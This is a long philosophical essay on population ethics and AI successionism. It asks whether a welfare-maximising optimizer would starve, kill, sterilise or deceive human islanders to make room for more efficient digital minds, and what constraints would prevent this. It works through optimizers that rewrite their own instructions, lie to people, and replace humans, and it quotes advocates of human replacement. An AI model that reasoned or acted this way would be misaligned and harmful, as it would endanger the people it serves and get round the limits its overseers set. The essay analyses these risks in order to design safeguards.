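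The islanders and the new minds all exist now, and no choice about the supply can change that, so nobody is extra on any of the four definitions. A unit of resources produces 0.1 units of welfare for an islander and 1 unit for a new mind. An optimizer that updates its list of existing beings and adds up their welfare therefore gives the minds everything, for a total of 50,000 units of welfare, and lets the islanders starve. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away", and simple utilitarianism requires us to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful.

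The engineer need not make a thousand minds. A single very fast one would have the same effect.

A designer could prevent this by fixing the list when the optimizer starts work. The optimizer would then always count the hundred islanders and ignore anyone who arrived later. It would starve the engineer's minds to keep the islanders alive, although the minds exist, may want to live, and would lose ten times as much. It would even starve them to spare one islander a day's discomfort. The optimizer's start date is a poor reason to count one existing being and ignore another.

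The two rules also lead to different behaviour before the engineer acts. If an optimizer with a fixed list foresees the engineer's plan, it has no reason to interfere unless the islanders would mind. It might start the minds itself, use their labour, and delete them when the surplus ran out.

An optimizer with an updating list has a strong reason to stop the engineer. Before the minds exist, its list contains only the islanders, and it can predict that its later decisions will kill them. It should be willing to sacrifice almost 5,000 units of their welfare to prevent that. Even if the chance of someone creating the minds were only one in ten, it should be willing to sacrifice up to 500, perhaps by banning computers or searching every boat. Shulman and Bostrom attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have reason to oppose the creation of posthumans whose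 claims would override their own.

If the optimizer could rewrite its instructions, it could more simply freeze the list before the engineer arrived. By its present standard, this has no downside and saves everyone. So an agent with foresight and the ability to change itself may not keep an updating list. In an agent without foresight, the updating list is more dangerous. The agent might start the minds because their first year's work would slightly benefit the islanders, then consult the updated list, which now includes the minds, and starve the islanders. Neither step would violate the rule, but together they would amount to replacement.

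If minds can divide, even a fixed list of people leaves unclear who is on it. Thornley imagines splitting the brain of a woman named Anna and putting each half into a replica of her body. Without the split, her life contains 80 units of welfare. If the split happens, she has 70 before it, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have 100 each afterward. Both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues into each. If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, a person-affecting view can treat the split as a loss for Anna, although surviving as two people seems better for her than dying. If neither is extra, creating more such successors counts as a benefit to someone already on the list.

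The second answer would let an optimizer replace most of the islanders. Suppose it could scan one islander and run a thousand digital copies, each continuing her life as fully as Lefty continues Anna's. The copies would gain 50,000 units in total, and the other 99 islanders would lose 4,950. Thornley considers the reply that the fault lies in adding up welfare or in always requiring the best outcome, rather than in the person-affecting part of the view. A designer could stop adding up welfare, for instance by counting all of an islander's copies as one person, but it would then be unclear what the optimizer owed to any one copy.

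### People born later

A fixed list excludes islanders who are not yet born. Suppose a couple has a daughter five years after the optimizer starts work. Her food takes 10 resource units a year, and the optimizer gives no weight to the welfare she gets from it. If her parents love her, their happiness gives the optimizer a reason to feed her, but it would have no such reason to feed an orphan. When the last of the original hundred islanders on the list dies, the optimizer has no reason to prefer any future to any other.

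A list that is updated over time includes the daughter from birth, but it provides no reason for her to be born. She could still go without food if digital minds are also on the list when she needs it.

Long-range plans are a further problem. Almost anything the optimizer does will affect who meets whom and when they conceive, so different plans will lead to different people. Suppose it starts a programme today that will crowd out the island's human population in a hundred years. The people who starve then would never have existed without the programme. If their lives were worth living until that point, then on a narrow view that compares their lives only with never existing, the plan has made no one worse off. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that we may have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries if they would harm people alive now, but presumably not if they would harm only a later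 generation whose members owe their existence to the decision. They add that a strict view of this kind would leave us with no moral reason to reduce the effects of climate change on future generations.

Designers could write a list that includes children from birth but always excludes digital minds. This would close the gap for children, but only by favouring a species or a family. Person-affecting principles alone give no reason to leave out a digital mind that already exists.

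### Miserable lives and the asymmetry

If extra people don't count at all, their suffering doesn't count either. In *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, Arrhenius (2003) describes a country that can adopt an energy policy that slightly benefits its present citizens but produces waste that will make future people miserable. Under any other policy, different people with very good lives would have existed instead. A strict comparativist has to favour the harmful policy, since only the present citizens exist in both outcomes.

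Suppose that a thousand minds on the island, each with a welfare of −1 a year, could do work that covered their upkeep and raised each islander's welfare by a hundredth of a unit. Over 50 years, the islanders would gain 50 units, and the minds' total welfare would be −50,000. An optimizer with a strict person-affecting view would create them. McMahan rejects purely person-affecting utilitarianism partly because it contains no objection to creating someone whose life would be wholly bad.

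The usual remedy is to count the bad lives of extra people and ignore the good ones. This fits the Asymmetry, the pair of common judgments that the debit view was meant to explain. They are that it is wrong to have a child who would be miserable, but that there is no duty to have a child who would be happy.

Arrhenius doubts that a person-affecting theorist can justify the difference. The argument that existence can't be better for someone than non-existence works equally well to show that it can't be worse. If a miserable person had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was better. A defender can appeal to complaints instead of comparisons, as Thomas does in a talk on his paper. Someone with a bad life exists and can complain about having been created, while nobody can complain about not having been created. This explains the Asymmetry fairly well, though a critic may ask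 what the complaint is about if the person is no worse off than if she had never existed.

How the optimizer adds up bad lives makes a large practical difference. If it only minimizes complaints and gives good lives no weight, it should never allow the islanders to have children, because sooner or later one of the children will have a bad life. Thomas illustrates the problem with Eve, whose welfare depends on a coin toss. She will have 100 units if the coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. If only the chance of harm counts, creating her is wrong.

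On Thomas's view, good new lives can therefore offset bad ones, but there is no reason to create good lives for their own sake. If the islanders' children would have good lives totalling 600 units and bad lives totalling −1,000, having them would be wrong, because the net total is −400. Eight new minds with 50 units each would bring that total to zero, so if there were room for them, the births would become permissible.

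Shulman and Bostrom describe a more demanding version, which includes an obligation to keep the net welfare of the future above zero. They note that it may attach great importance to creating super-beneficiaries as an offset. Suppose that someone elsewhere has made beings whose future lives will contain 20,000 units more suffering than happiness, and that the optimizer can't help them. The islanders' 5,000 units still leave the total 15,000 below zero. Replacing one islander with ten new minds adds a net 450 units, so an asymmetry that a designer added to prevent misery would require the optimizer to kill and replace 34 islanders, about a third of the population.

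### Narrow and wide views

Even if person-affecting views count bad lives, they face the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous and philosophers long regarded as the most serious objection to them. Suppose that we can create either Amy, with a lifetime welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a lifetime welfare of 100. Creating Amy would be worse for nobody, but it seems wrong to many people, like the decision of Parfit's woman who would not wait to conceive.

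If we can create either Amy or Bobby, and Bobby would have 99 more units of welfare, narrow views permit creating Amy, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a wide view on which a person in one outcome can have a different person as their counterpart in another. Each outcome here contains one new person, so Amy and Bobby are counterparts, and creating Amy counts as a loss of 99 units.

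Views also differ over whether new lives can justify costs to people who exist anyway. Thomas calls a view hard if it forbids creating good lives at any such cost, and soft if the new lives' welfare can make the cost permissible. He gives formulas for all four combinations. On the wide, hard view, the strength of the reason to choose outcome *x* over outcome *y*, when *x* contains at least as many people, is

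(*N*ₓ − *N*ᵧ) + (*M*ₓ − *M*ᵧ) + *E*ₓ if *E*ₓ is negative

*N* is the total welfare of people who exist in both outcomes. *M* is the welfare of new people who have a match in the other outcome, and *E* is the welfare of the remaining new people. Since nothing determines which new people have matches, Thomas gives each of them the average.

In the worked case, the islanders die without descendants, so all thousand new minds are left over. The formula gives their positive welfare no weight and favors keeping the islanders by 5,000. Suppose instead that the island's supply continues for another 80 years. If the optimizer keeps the islanders, a hundred descendants will be born as they die, each with a lifetime welfare of 80. If it kills the islanders now, a thousand minds can run for the full 130 years, each with a lifetime welfare of 130 in the lower-welfare version or 260 in the higher-welfare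 version.

A hundred of the minds now have matches among the descendants. In the better version, these minds have 26,000 units in total, while the descendants would have had 8,000. This gain of 18,000 outweighs the islanders' loss of 5,000, so the wide view requires the optimizer to kill the islanders. In the other version, where the minds are only as happy as people, the matched minds gain exactly 5,000 and the two options tie. If the minds were even slightly happier, the wide view would require replacement.

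| View | Worked case, either version | With descendants, cheap version | With descendants, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and hard | keep | keep | keep |
| Narrow and soft | either | either | either |
| Wide and hard | keep | either | replace |
| Wide and soft | either | either | replace |

Only the narrow, hard view protects the islanders throughout. The soft views never forbid replacement here, and Thomas notes that they always permit an act that maximizes expected total welfare. A designer who chose a soft view would be relying on nothing else leading the optimizer to kill the islanders.

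The wide views depend on matching a human descendant with a digital mind, which a designer could refuse to do. Thomas discusses the philosopher David Boonin's case of choosing between creating a horse and creating a human. The horse would have only the modest welfare of a good horse's life, but few people would think it wrong to create it. Thomas suggests that perhaps two humans can be counterparts while a human and a horse cannot. If humans and digital minds can't be counterparts either, the wide, hard view would protect the islanders from digital minds, but not from genetically improved people happy enough to outweigh the islanders' loss.

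### Thornley's dilemma

This table gives a designer who wants to protect the islanders good reason to prefer a narrow view. More philosophers now accept that creating Amy is permissible, and they may regard the non-identity problem as settled. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley 2024) presents a harder case for them by adding a third option.

| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare |
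|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view permits either of the first two options when they are the only ones. Thornley argues that every answer is implausible once all three are available.

If option 1 is still permissible, we may give Amy a welfare of 1 even though option 3 would give her 10 and create Bobby with a good life. A defender can reply that option 3 harms Bobby, who could have had 100 under option 2. Thornley answers that it harms him only in a technical sense, in which I would harm a stranger by giving him £10 when I could have given him £11. That harm is a reason to choose option 2 over option 3, but not a reason to choose option 1, where Bobby doesn't exist.

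If option 3 is permissible, we may make Bobby 90 units worse off in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, since total welfare is 100 in option 2 and only 20 in option 3. One reply is that Bobby's existence depends on our choice, because we could have chosen option 1, where he doesn't exist. Thornley thinks it is important to avoid making a particular person worse off, whether or not we could have avoided creating him.

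The remaining answer is that only option 2 is permissible. Adding option 3 then makes option 1 wrong, even though option 3 is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. A defender can say that option 1 becomes wrong because Amy could now have had 10, but that seems to be a reason to switch to option 3, which is better for her, rather than to option 2, in which she never lives.

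I find this last answer the easiest to accept. Thornley agrees that option 2 is the right choice in the three-option case, and person-affecting views already allow an extra option to change what is permissible. But the answer is still strange, and an optimizer that followed it could switch between killing someone and sparing them because of an option it would never take.

Wide views avoid this problem, since they require Bobby's creation from the start. Thornley objects to them with a case involving two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at 1, and pulling the second prevents the creation of Bobby at 100. If someone has lashed the levers together, we must pull both or neither, and a wide view implies that pulling both is wrong. If the levers are separate and we decide about Amy first, a defender of wide views has three options.

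- Pulling both levers is wrong only when they are lashed together. Separating them does add options, namely creating both people or neither. But we could still create Bobby alone, so a view that condemns creating the worse-off person should still condemn creating Amy alone.
- Pulling the first lever is wrong. This would forbid giving Amy a good life even though Bobby could still have his. A defender might say it is wrong only if we already intend not to create Bobby, but on a person-affecting view that intention is morally neutral.
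- Pulling the second lever is wrong only if we have pulled the first. A friend who asked whether to have a child would then need to tell us about her earlier children, although the answer might make no difference to any of them. It also means that we are sometimes required to create a happy person, which person-affecting views were supposed to deny.

Every population view has some implausible implications, so a defender may accept one of these to avoid the total view's. But for an optimizer with a wide view, who lives can depend on how it divides up its decisions. In the better version with descendants, an optimizer with the wide, hard view kills the islanders at the start if it makes one plan for all 130 years. If it plans only for the first 50, it keeps the islanders, because the new minds then have no human counterparts. If the islanders' children have been born by the time it plans again,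 it keeps them too.

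## Replacement without killing

An optimizer could free the island for new minds without ending anyone's life early. It would only have to prevent the islanders from having children and wait for them to die of old age. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) argues that humanity should one day choose this course for itself.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways we choose, including consciousness, emotion and the ability to form relationships. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave us, such as bodies that decay with age, desires for things we can't have, and cruelty to each other.

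He then adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle. According to this principle, we should make future generations much better off whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different beings would exist as a result. The last clause matters because artificial successors would be different beings from the children people would otherwise have had.

Shiller also argues that the land, energy and raw materials that sustain people could more efficiently sustain artificial creatures with better lives. He therefore proposes the Artificial Replacement Thesis, that once we can design such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to them. He compares this to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select whichever of their possible children has the best expected life. Shiller thinks the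 reason for replacement is stronger than this principle alone implies, because a lasting utopia would also benefit every later generation. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller also says that nobody should force extinction on others and nobody should commit suicide for it. One generation could have artificial successors instead of children, or humanity could shrink gradually. If each generation on the island were half the size of the last, the hundred islanders would have 50 children and 25 grandchildren, and every person not born would leave enough resources for ten new minds. Shiller doesn't propose to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or only the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. Because his principle applies only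 when we would sacrifice little, the last humans would also have to live in relative comfort. He sees no reason for them to despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

### From avoiding harm to providing benefits

Shiller supports his moral premise with a more widely accepted one, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. It forbids us to improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us, and it too applies even if our choice changes who will exist. Most people would agree that we may not keep warming the planet for our own gain, even though the people who suffer from the warming will owe their existence to our decision. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm should also accept the duty to benefit, because it is hard to find a morally relevant difference between them.

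One possible difference is between doing something and allowing it. Shiller finds this distinction suspect, and thinks people confuse it with the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. That second distinction doesn't separate his two principles. Another possible difference is between lowering people's welfare and failing to raise it. But a policy that changes who will exist doesn't raise or lower anyone's welfare. It produces one group of people instead of another group with a different level of welfare. A duty not to lower future welfare must then be a duty not to choose the lower level, which amounts to a duty to choose the higher one.

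A critic could try to measure harm and benefit against the course history is already taking. Shiller replies that there may be no such course when the future depends so closely on what we do. This reply is more convincing when applied to an optimizer that controls every supply on the island than when applied to the islanders. The islanders will have children unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it, and that seems a clear enough default.

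The argument about identity is also weaker against narrow person-affecting views than against wide ones. Someone who condemns climate change on the basis of a wide view must also prefer happier successors, unless she denies that a digital mind can be the counterpart of a human child. Narrow views permit creating the worse-off of two possible people, so they are incompatible with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle in the form that Shiller needs. Their defenders must therefore object to climate change on other grounds, such as the harm to children already alive or the creation of people whose lives will be wholly bad.

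Shiller's second argument is that we must give some weight to benefits, because most large policies will have both good and bad effects in the far future, and if only the bad effects counted, we might not be allowed to adopt any of them. This shows that benefits can make up for harms, but not that we have a reason to provide benefits for their own sake. Thomas's view, which counts good new lives only as offsets to bad ones, would permit the policies Shiller has in mind without recommending replacement.

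### Human imperfection, improvement and diversity

Someone might accept the principle but deny that artificial lives would be better. If we could have whatever we wanted, our lives might be happy but meaningless, since nothing would be hard enough to count as an achievement. Shiller grants that obstacles can improve a life but thinks it very unlikely that people happen to have the best possible amount of hardship. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will value financial stability more when they achieve it. If some imperfections are good for us, designers could give artificial creatures just those. They could even make creatures that look for romantic love and usually fail to find it because of their own insecurities. Overcoming a limit may be worth less if you set it yourself, but these creatures wouldn't choose their limits any more than we chose ours.

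Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair, and that many of our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment, so it will probably be easier to start from scratch. Improved people would still need food and space. If medicine doubled each islander's welfare to 2 units a year, a hundred islanders would have 200 in total, while a thousand new minds in the cheap version would have 1,000.

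People might also be worth preserving for the sake of diversity, as pandas and blue whales are. Shiller has several replies. Artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and if they needed only part of the Earth, the rest could return to nature. It may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. And if the human species has value as a species, a few small communities would be enough to preserve it. Shiller concedes something to the objection with this last reply, but keeping a few communities wouldn't help most of the people who might otherwise have been born.

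Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, and he names three ways to resist it. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but precarious, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. The sceptic could also claim that humans have some value that nothing else can replace. Shiller can't see what that value would be, and thinks it ad hoc to appeal to our being natural. Some philosophers would answer that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. Finally, the sceptic could hold that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller calls an extreme view with few adherents. But a person-affecting view need not be so extreme, since it can hold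 that we owe it to future people not to make their lives miserable without holding that we owe anyone the best successors we could create.

### Protections that no longer work

Suppose, as in the case with descendants, that the island's supply lasts for 130 years. If the islanders have children, a hundred descendants will each have a lifetime welfare of 80. If the islanders die childless, a thousand new minds can run for the remaining 80 years.

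| Course | Remaining welfare of the present islanders | Total, cheap version | Total, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The islanders live out their lives and have descendants | 5,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| The islanders live out their lives, then new minds replace them | 5,000 | 85,000 | 165,000 |
| The optimizer kills the islanders now | 0 | 130,000 | 260,000 |

An optimizer with the total view would prefer to kill the islanders at once. A constraint against killing prevents this, at a loss of 45,000 units in the cheap version and 95,000 in the better one. The optimizer would then choose the remaining option in which the islanders die childless. The constraint saves everyone alive now, but it gives the optimizer no reason to let them have descendants.

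A rule against killing also doesn't limit how the optimizer prevents births. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines that chimps raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas became intelligent and morally good, "peacefully sterilized the chimps, and took over the planet". Secretly sterilizing the islanders would kill nobody. A broader constraint against interfering with people's bodies would forbid it, but the optimizer could still pay islanders not to have children, or give them digital companions so agreeable that few looked for a human partner. It is unclear whether Shiller's limits would rule this out, since nobody would be forcing the islanders to do anything.

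Person-affecting views also protect the islanders less here. If only people who already exist count, having descendants and dying childless are equally good, because the islanders have 5,000 units either way. The narrow, hard view protected the islanders in every version of the earlier cases, but it permits either course here, since the descendants and the new minds are both extra. On the wide, hard view, a hundred of the minds have counterparts among the descendants. If each mind has 80 units, the same as each descendant, the two courses tie. If each mind has 160, the matched minds gain 8,000 in total, and the view requires the islanders to die childless.

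When two options are tied, a very small difference can decide between them. If raising children reduced the islanders' own welfare by one unit overall, an optimizer that counted only the islanders would ensure that no children were born.

### What the last generation would lose

Having descendants could also be better for the islanders themselves. Many of them probably want children, and a wish to be a parent is about one's own life, so it counts even on theories that leave out desires about the wider world. They may also need later generations to exist, even though they will never meet them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued this with two thought experiments, which Danaher retells in *Why we should create artificial offspring*.

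In the first of Scheffler's two scenarios, you will live a long and normal life, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. Scheffler expects that this knowledge would fill you with grief and make many of your projects seem pointless, although the catastrophe won't shorten your life. There is less reason to look for a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody will be left to need it. In the second scenario, everyone alive is infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early. Since this too would cause despair, our concern can't be only for the early deaths of people we love. He concludes that much of what gives our lives value depends on what he calls the collective afterlife, the people who will go on living after we die.

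If Scheffler is right, living out one's life in comfort is not enough for it to go well. Suppose that having no successors would halve each islander's welfare, from 1 to 0.5 a year. Together they would lose 2,500 units, and an optimizer that counted only their welfare would try to ensure that they had descendants. On the total view, the loss would be far too small to make descendants a better choice than new minds. In the cheap version, new minds would have 72,000 more units than descendants, so each islander would have to lose more than 720 units, or more than 14 a year, to change the result. In the better version, each would have to lose more than 1,520 units.

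Shiller's principle is harder to apply because it depends on whether the loss is comparatively small. A loss of 2,500 units is about a thirtieth of the gain, but it is half of everything the islanders have left. His requirement that the last generation live in relative comfort suggests he wouldn't accept this loss.

A hedonist optimizer might avoid the despair by lying, perhaps by telling the islanders that thriving human colonies existed overseas. Danaher notes that Scheffler came to think the actual existence of later generations must matter, because we wouldn't be reassured now by the offer of a pill that made us falsely believe in them. The islanders could object to the lie on the same grounds, but only under a theory of welfare that counts more than how their lives feel.

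Danaher thinks the successors could be artificial. In the infertility case, people despair about the end of humanity even though they have no family connection to most of it. He infers that later beings need not share our genes, as long as they live roughly as we do, with similar values and ways of thinking, and carry on our projects in science, art and morality. Artificial offspring might do this better than human children because they would be less fragile and could survive long journeys into space. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its life meaning. Hardier successors would help with this objection because they could at least keep the scheme going for longer.

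To test his claim, Danaher changes the first thought experiment so that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings who share our outlook, and a disaster will destroy them 30 days after we die. He expects us to feel much the same despair. Perhaps we would, but this shows only that we could come to care about artificial successors, not that having them would make up for having no human ones. Similarly, a parent would grieve for either of two children without thinking that one could replace the other.

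Even if the argument succeeds, it restricts the optimizer's choice of successors. Danaher says they must not be drastically different from us, or they may no longer care about our projects. The islanders would therefore get no comfort from hedonium or from minds that only want fourteen stars to exist. Suitable successors might need more resources, but if each used 5 units a year, the island could support 200 of them. If each had a welfare of 1 a year, their total welfare over 80 years would be 16,000, still twice that of the descendants.

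Danaher is concerned with meaning in the lives of people alive now. He does not argue for extinction, and says that people could keep having children while also building artificial offspring. But if he is right that artificial offspring can give our lives the same meaning as children do, Shiller's proposal loses one of its main drawbacks.

### The dispute over AI successionism

In 2025 and 2026, journalists and technologists discussed the question as "AI successionism". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel applies the term to people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. In September 2025, she attended a symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized it, and the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind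 and xAI.

Some arguments for a successor appeal to welfare. Faggella told the symposium that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? This is close to the total view, and it depends on the successors being conscious. Another of his arguments depends less on how anyone feels. Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes in "potentia", roughly the spark of life, and thinks we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

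Other successionists appeal to intelligence or to the direction of evolution. Google's co-founder Larry Page has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and Vox reports that in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of his faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. By October 2026, Musk seemed to have moved towards Page's position. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines (see Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*), although Musk didn't mention in the post what would happen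 to humans.

An optimizer that promotes welfare has no reason to replace us just because our successors would be more intelligent or the next stage of life. A very intelligent system might feel nothing, and on hedonism it would have no welfare, however far it spread. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes such a successor, a cloud of tiny robots that turns everything into paperclips and has no interest in art or philosophy. An account of how life develops also doesn't show that the next stage is better. Shapiro, who used to be a successionist, still finds it compelling that nothing physical makes humans special and that machines can redesign themselves in ways we can't. Those points give us a reason to expect machines to surpass us, but we would need a separate argument to show that they should have our resources.

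Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). Danaher would agree that human DNA isn't sacred. But the comparison with children supports only letting AIs go their own way, not letting them kill humans, since few people think that children may kill their parents.

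Unlike Shiller, some successionists accept killing. Michael Druggan, then an xAI employee, wrote that if a superintelligence used the atoms in our bodies to build data centres, we should "accept that fate". *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) reports that Musk fired Druggan. Others seem closer to favouring extinction by choice. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he has met AI workers who think it unethical to have human babies because people should commit themselves to the AI of the future.

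Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the universe itself wants more intelligence, but it is weaker against the argument from welfare, because the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors. To answer that argument, she would also need to explain why their possible lives give us no reason to create them, as person-affecting views try to do. She admits that successionists are right that human beings won't stay the same for a million years, and she thinks traditional humanism has no good account of which changes to welcome.

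The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the term "AI successionism", which both Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström have used in essays. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term hides a second group, who reject replacement by separate AIs but hope to turn themselves into digital beings. Some of this group say that unmodified humans could live alongside them. Torres finds this implausible because the humans would be useless to their successors and would take up resources the successors could use. An optimizer with the total view would reason this way, but successors with other values might not.

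Torres also doubts that people who uploaded their minds to a computer would survive. If someone copied an upload and then destroyed one of the two copies, the original person would be both alive and dead, a puzzle much like Thornley's about Anna. If Torres is right, a population that chose to upload itself would be replacing itself by a kind of mass suicide, while believing that everyone had survived.

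Other critics ask why the idea appeals to people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that it relieves the discomfort of working on a technology that might destroy humanity, because a good successor would make the outcome less tragic. This may explain why some people believe it, but it wouldn't make Shiller's premises any less plausible.

A related dispute concerns handing control to a benevolent AI while people live on. Teslo writes in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people building AI in San Francisco see this as one of the better outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he does not support it, but Williams doubts him in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). Supporting a handover doesn't commit anyone to replacement, but an AI with that much control could decide how much to set aside for human children, and would be in the same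 position as the optimizer on the island.

Replacement has little public support. Torres writes that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. Torres cites no survey, but Samuel also expects most people to find the idea repugnant. Under Shiller's rule against forcing extinction on people who don't want it, replacement would have to wait until they changed their minds, but an optimizer that followed the rule would still have a reason to try to bring that about.

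## Constraints, priority and the value of particular individuals

Designers who want to protect the islanders can add a feature for that purpose, such as extra weight for people who already exist or a rule against killing, instead of relying on a theory of welfare or a population view. Some of these features would fail once new minds needed few enough resources, but others would work no matter how few they needed.

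### Extra weight

An optimizer could add up welfare as before but multiply every loss to an existing person by some number *K*. As with the multiplier for Mill's higher pleasures, *K* must be above 10 to protect the islanders in the cheap version and above 20 in the better version.

The required weight rises as each new mind needs fewer resources. If each needed a tenth as many, the island could support 10,000 of them, and *K* would have to be above 100 in the cheap version. At Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 to one, it would have to be above 120. The designers would have to choose the weight before anyone knew how efficient digital minds could become, and the optimizer might then design more efficient ones.

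McMahan gives existing individuals this sort of priority because he thinks the reason to satisfy someone's interest in a benefit is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone. A modest priority is enough to prevent one-to-one replacement. Killing an islander to make room for one new mind loses 50 units and gains 50 or 100, so any *K* above 2 would protect her. But McMahan accepts that a very large number of better lives could outweigh even a much stronger priority, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism.

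A high *K*, like a heavy weight on frustrated desires, counts against having children. If *K* is 100, the 80 units of welfare in a child's life justify losses of at most 0.8 units to people already alive, or about ten months of one islander's welfare. Many births would still be worthwhile because parents who want a child gain from having one, but the neighbours would have little reason to give anything up for the child's sake.

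Large enough numbers can outweigh any finite weight. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) discusses T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the staff would have to interrupt a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us think they should help Jones however many people are watching. Giving his pain extra weight because he is badly off only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh it.

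Lexical priority has no such limit. If losses to existing people have it, no amount of welfare for new beings can make up for any of them, so the islanders are safe however few resources new minds require. But their trivial interests then have the same priority as their lives. The optimizer could not run a single happy mind on spare power if the noise would keep one islander awake for a minute. Chappell and Meissner make a similar objection to giving absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Taken literally, that priority would require giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth instead of preventing a nuclear war that would start after that person's death.

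The designers could limit the priority to serious losses, such as death. Chappell and Meissner retell Parfit's argument against a rule of this kind. Suppose we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. If a community of just over a million people follows this rule once for each member, everyone gains a year. But they all end up worse off than if they had chosen the minutes every time, which would have given each of them about a million minutes, or roughly two years.

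Parfit's argument depends on the same people getting either the years or the minutes. On the island, the optimizer chooses between letting the islanders live out their remaining years and creating new minds. However often it chose the islanders, it would make no islander worse off. The argument therefore counts against ranking large benefits above small ones within a population, but not against ranking an islander's survival above the creation of new minds.

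### Constraints and penalties

McMahan concludes that the best way to deny that persons are replaceable is to accept constraints against harming or killing people who have not made themselves liable to it, as an attacker does. A specification could include a rule against killing in two ways that look alike but work differently. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of an option *x*, and *k*(*x*) the number of people the optimizer kills if it chooses *x*.

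- Constraint: discard every option in which *k*(*x*) is above 0, then choose the remaining option with the highest *V*(*x*).
- Penalty: choose the option with the highest *V*(*x*) − *D* × *k*(*x*), where *D* is a fixed number of units for each killing.

Under the constraint, the optimizer rules out killing before it compares totals, so it makes no difference whether replacement minds would need fewer resources. The penalty only counts against killing, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. The table shows how high the weight *K* or the penalty *D* must be to protect the islanders if the optimizer otherwise uses the total view.

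| Resource units a year per new mind | *K*, if welfare is 1 a year | *K*, if welfare is 2 a year | *D*, if welfare is 1 a year | *D*, if welfare is 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 10 | above 20 | above 450 | above 950 |
| 0.1 | above 100 | above 200 | above 4,950 | above 9,950 |
| 0.01 | above 1,000 | above 2,000 | above 49,950 | above 99,950 |

A penalty of 1,000 units is twenty times the welfare each islander has left. It would protect the islanders in both versions of the worked case, but not if the minds replacing them needed only a tenth as many resources.

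A penalty can even give the optimizer reason to kill. If it covers killings by anyone, the optimizer should kill one innocent islander whenever this is the only way to stop someone else from killing two. Restricting the penalty to the optimizer's own killings only partly solves the problem. If the optimizer foresees that a fault in its machinery will make it kill two people next week, it might kill one today to prevent this. A constraint on what it does now would forbid today's killing.

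McMahan does not regard any constraint as absolute. He allows that replacing a person could be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, and suggests that it may be enough if replacement is never permissible in practice. This is reassuring when humans are the ones deciding, because they will probably never have to choose between one person and thousands of happier successors, but an optimizer that can manufacture minds may face that choice every day.

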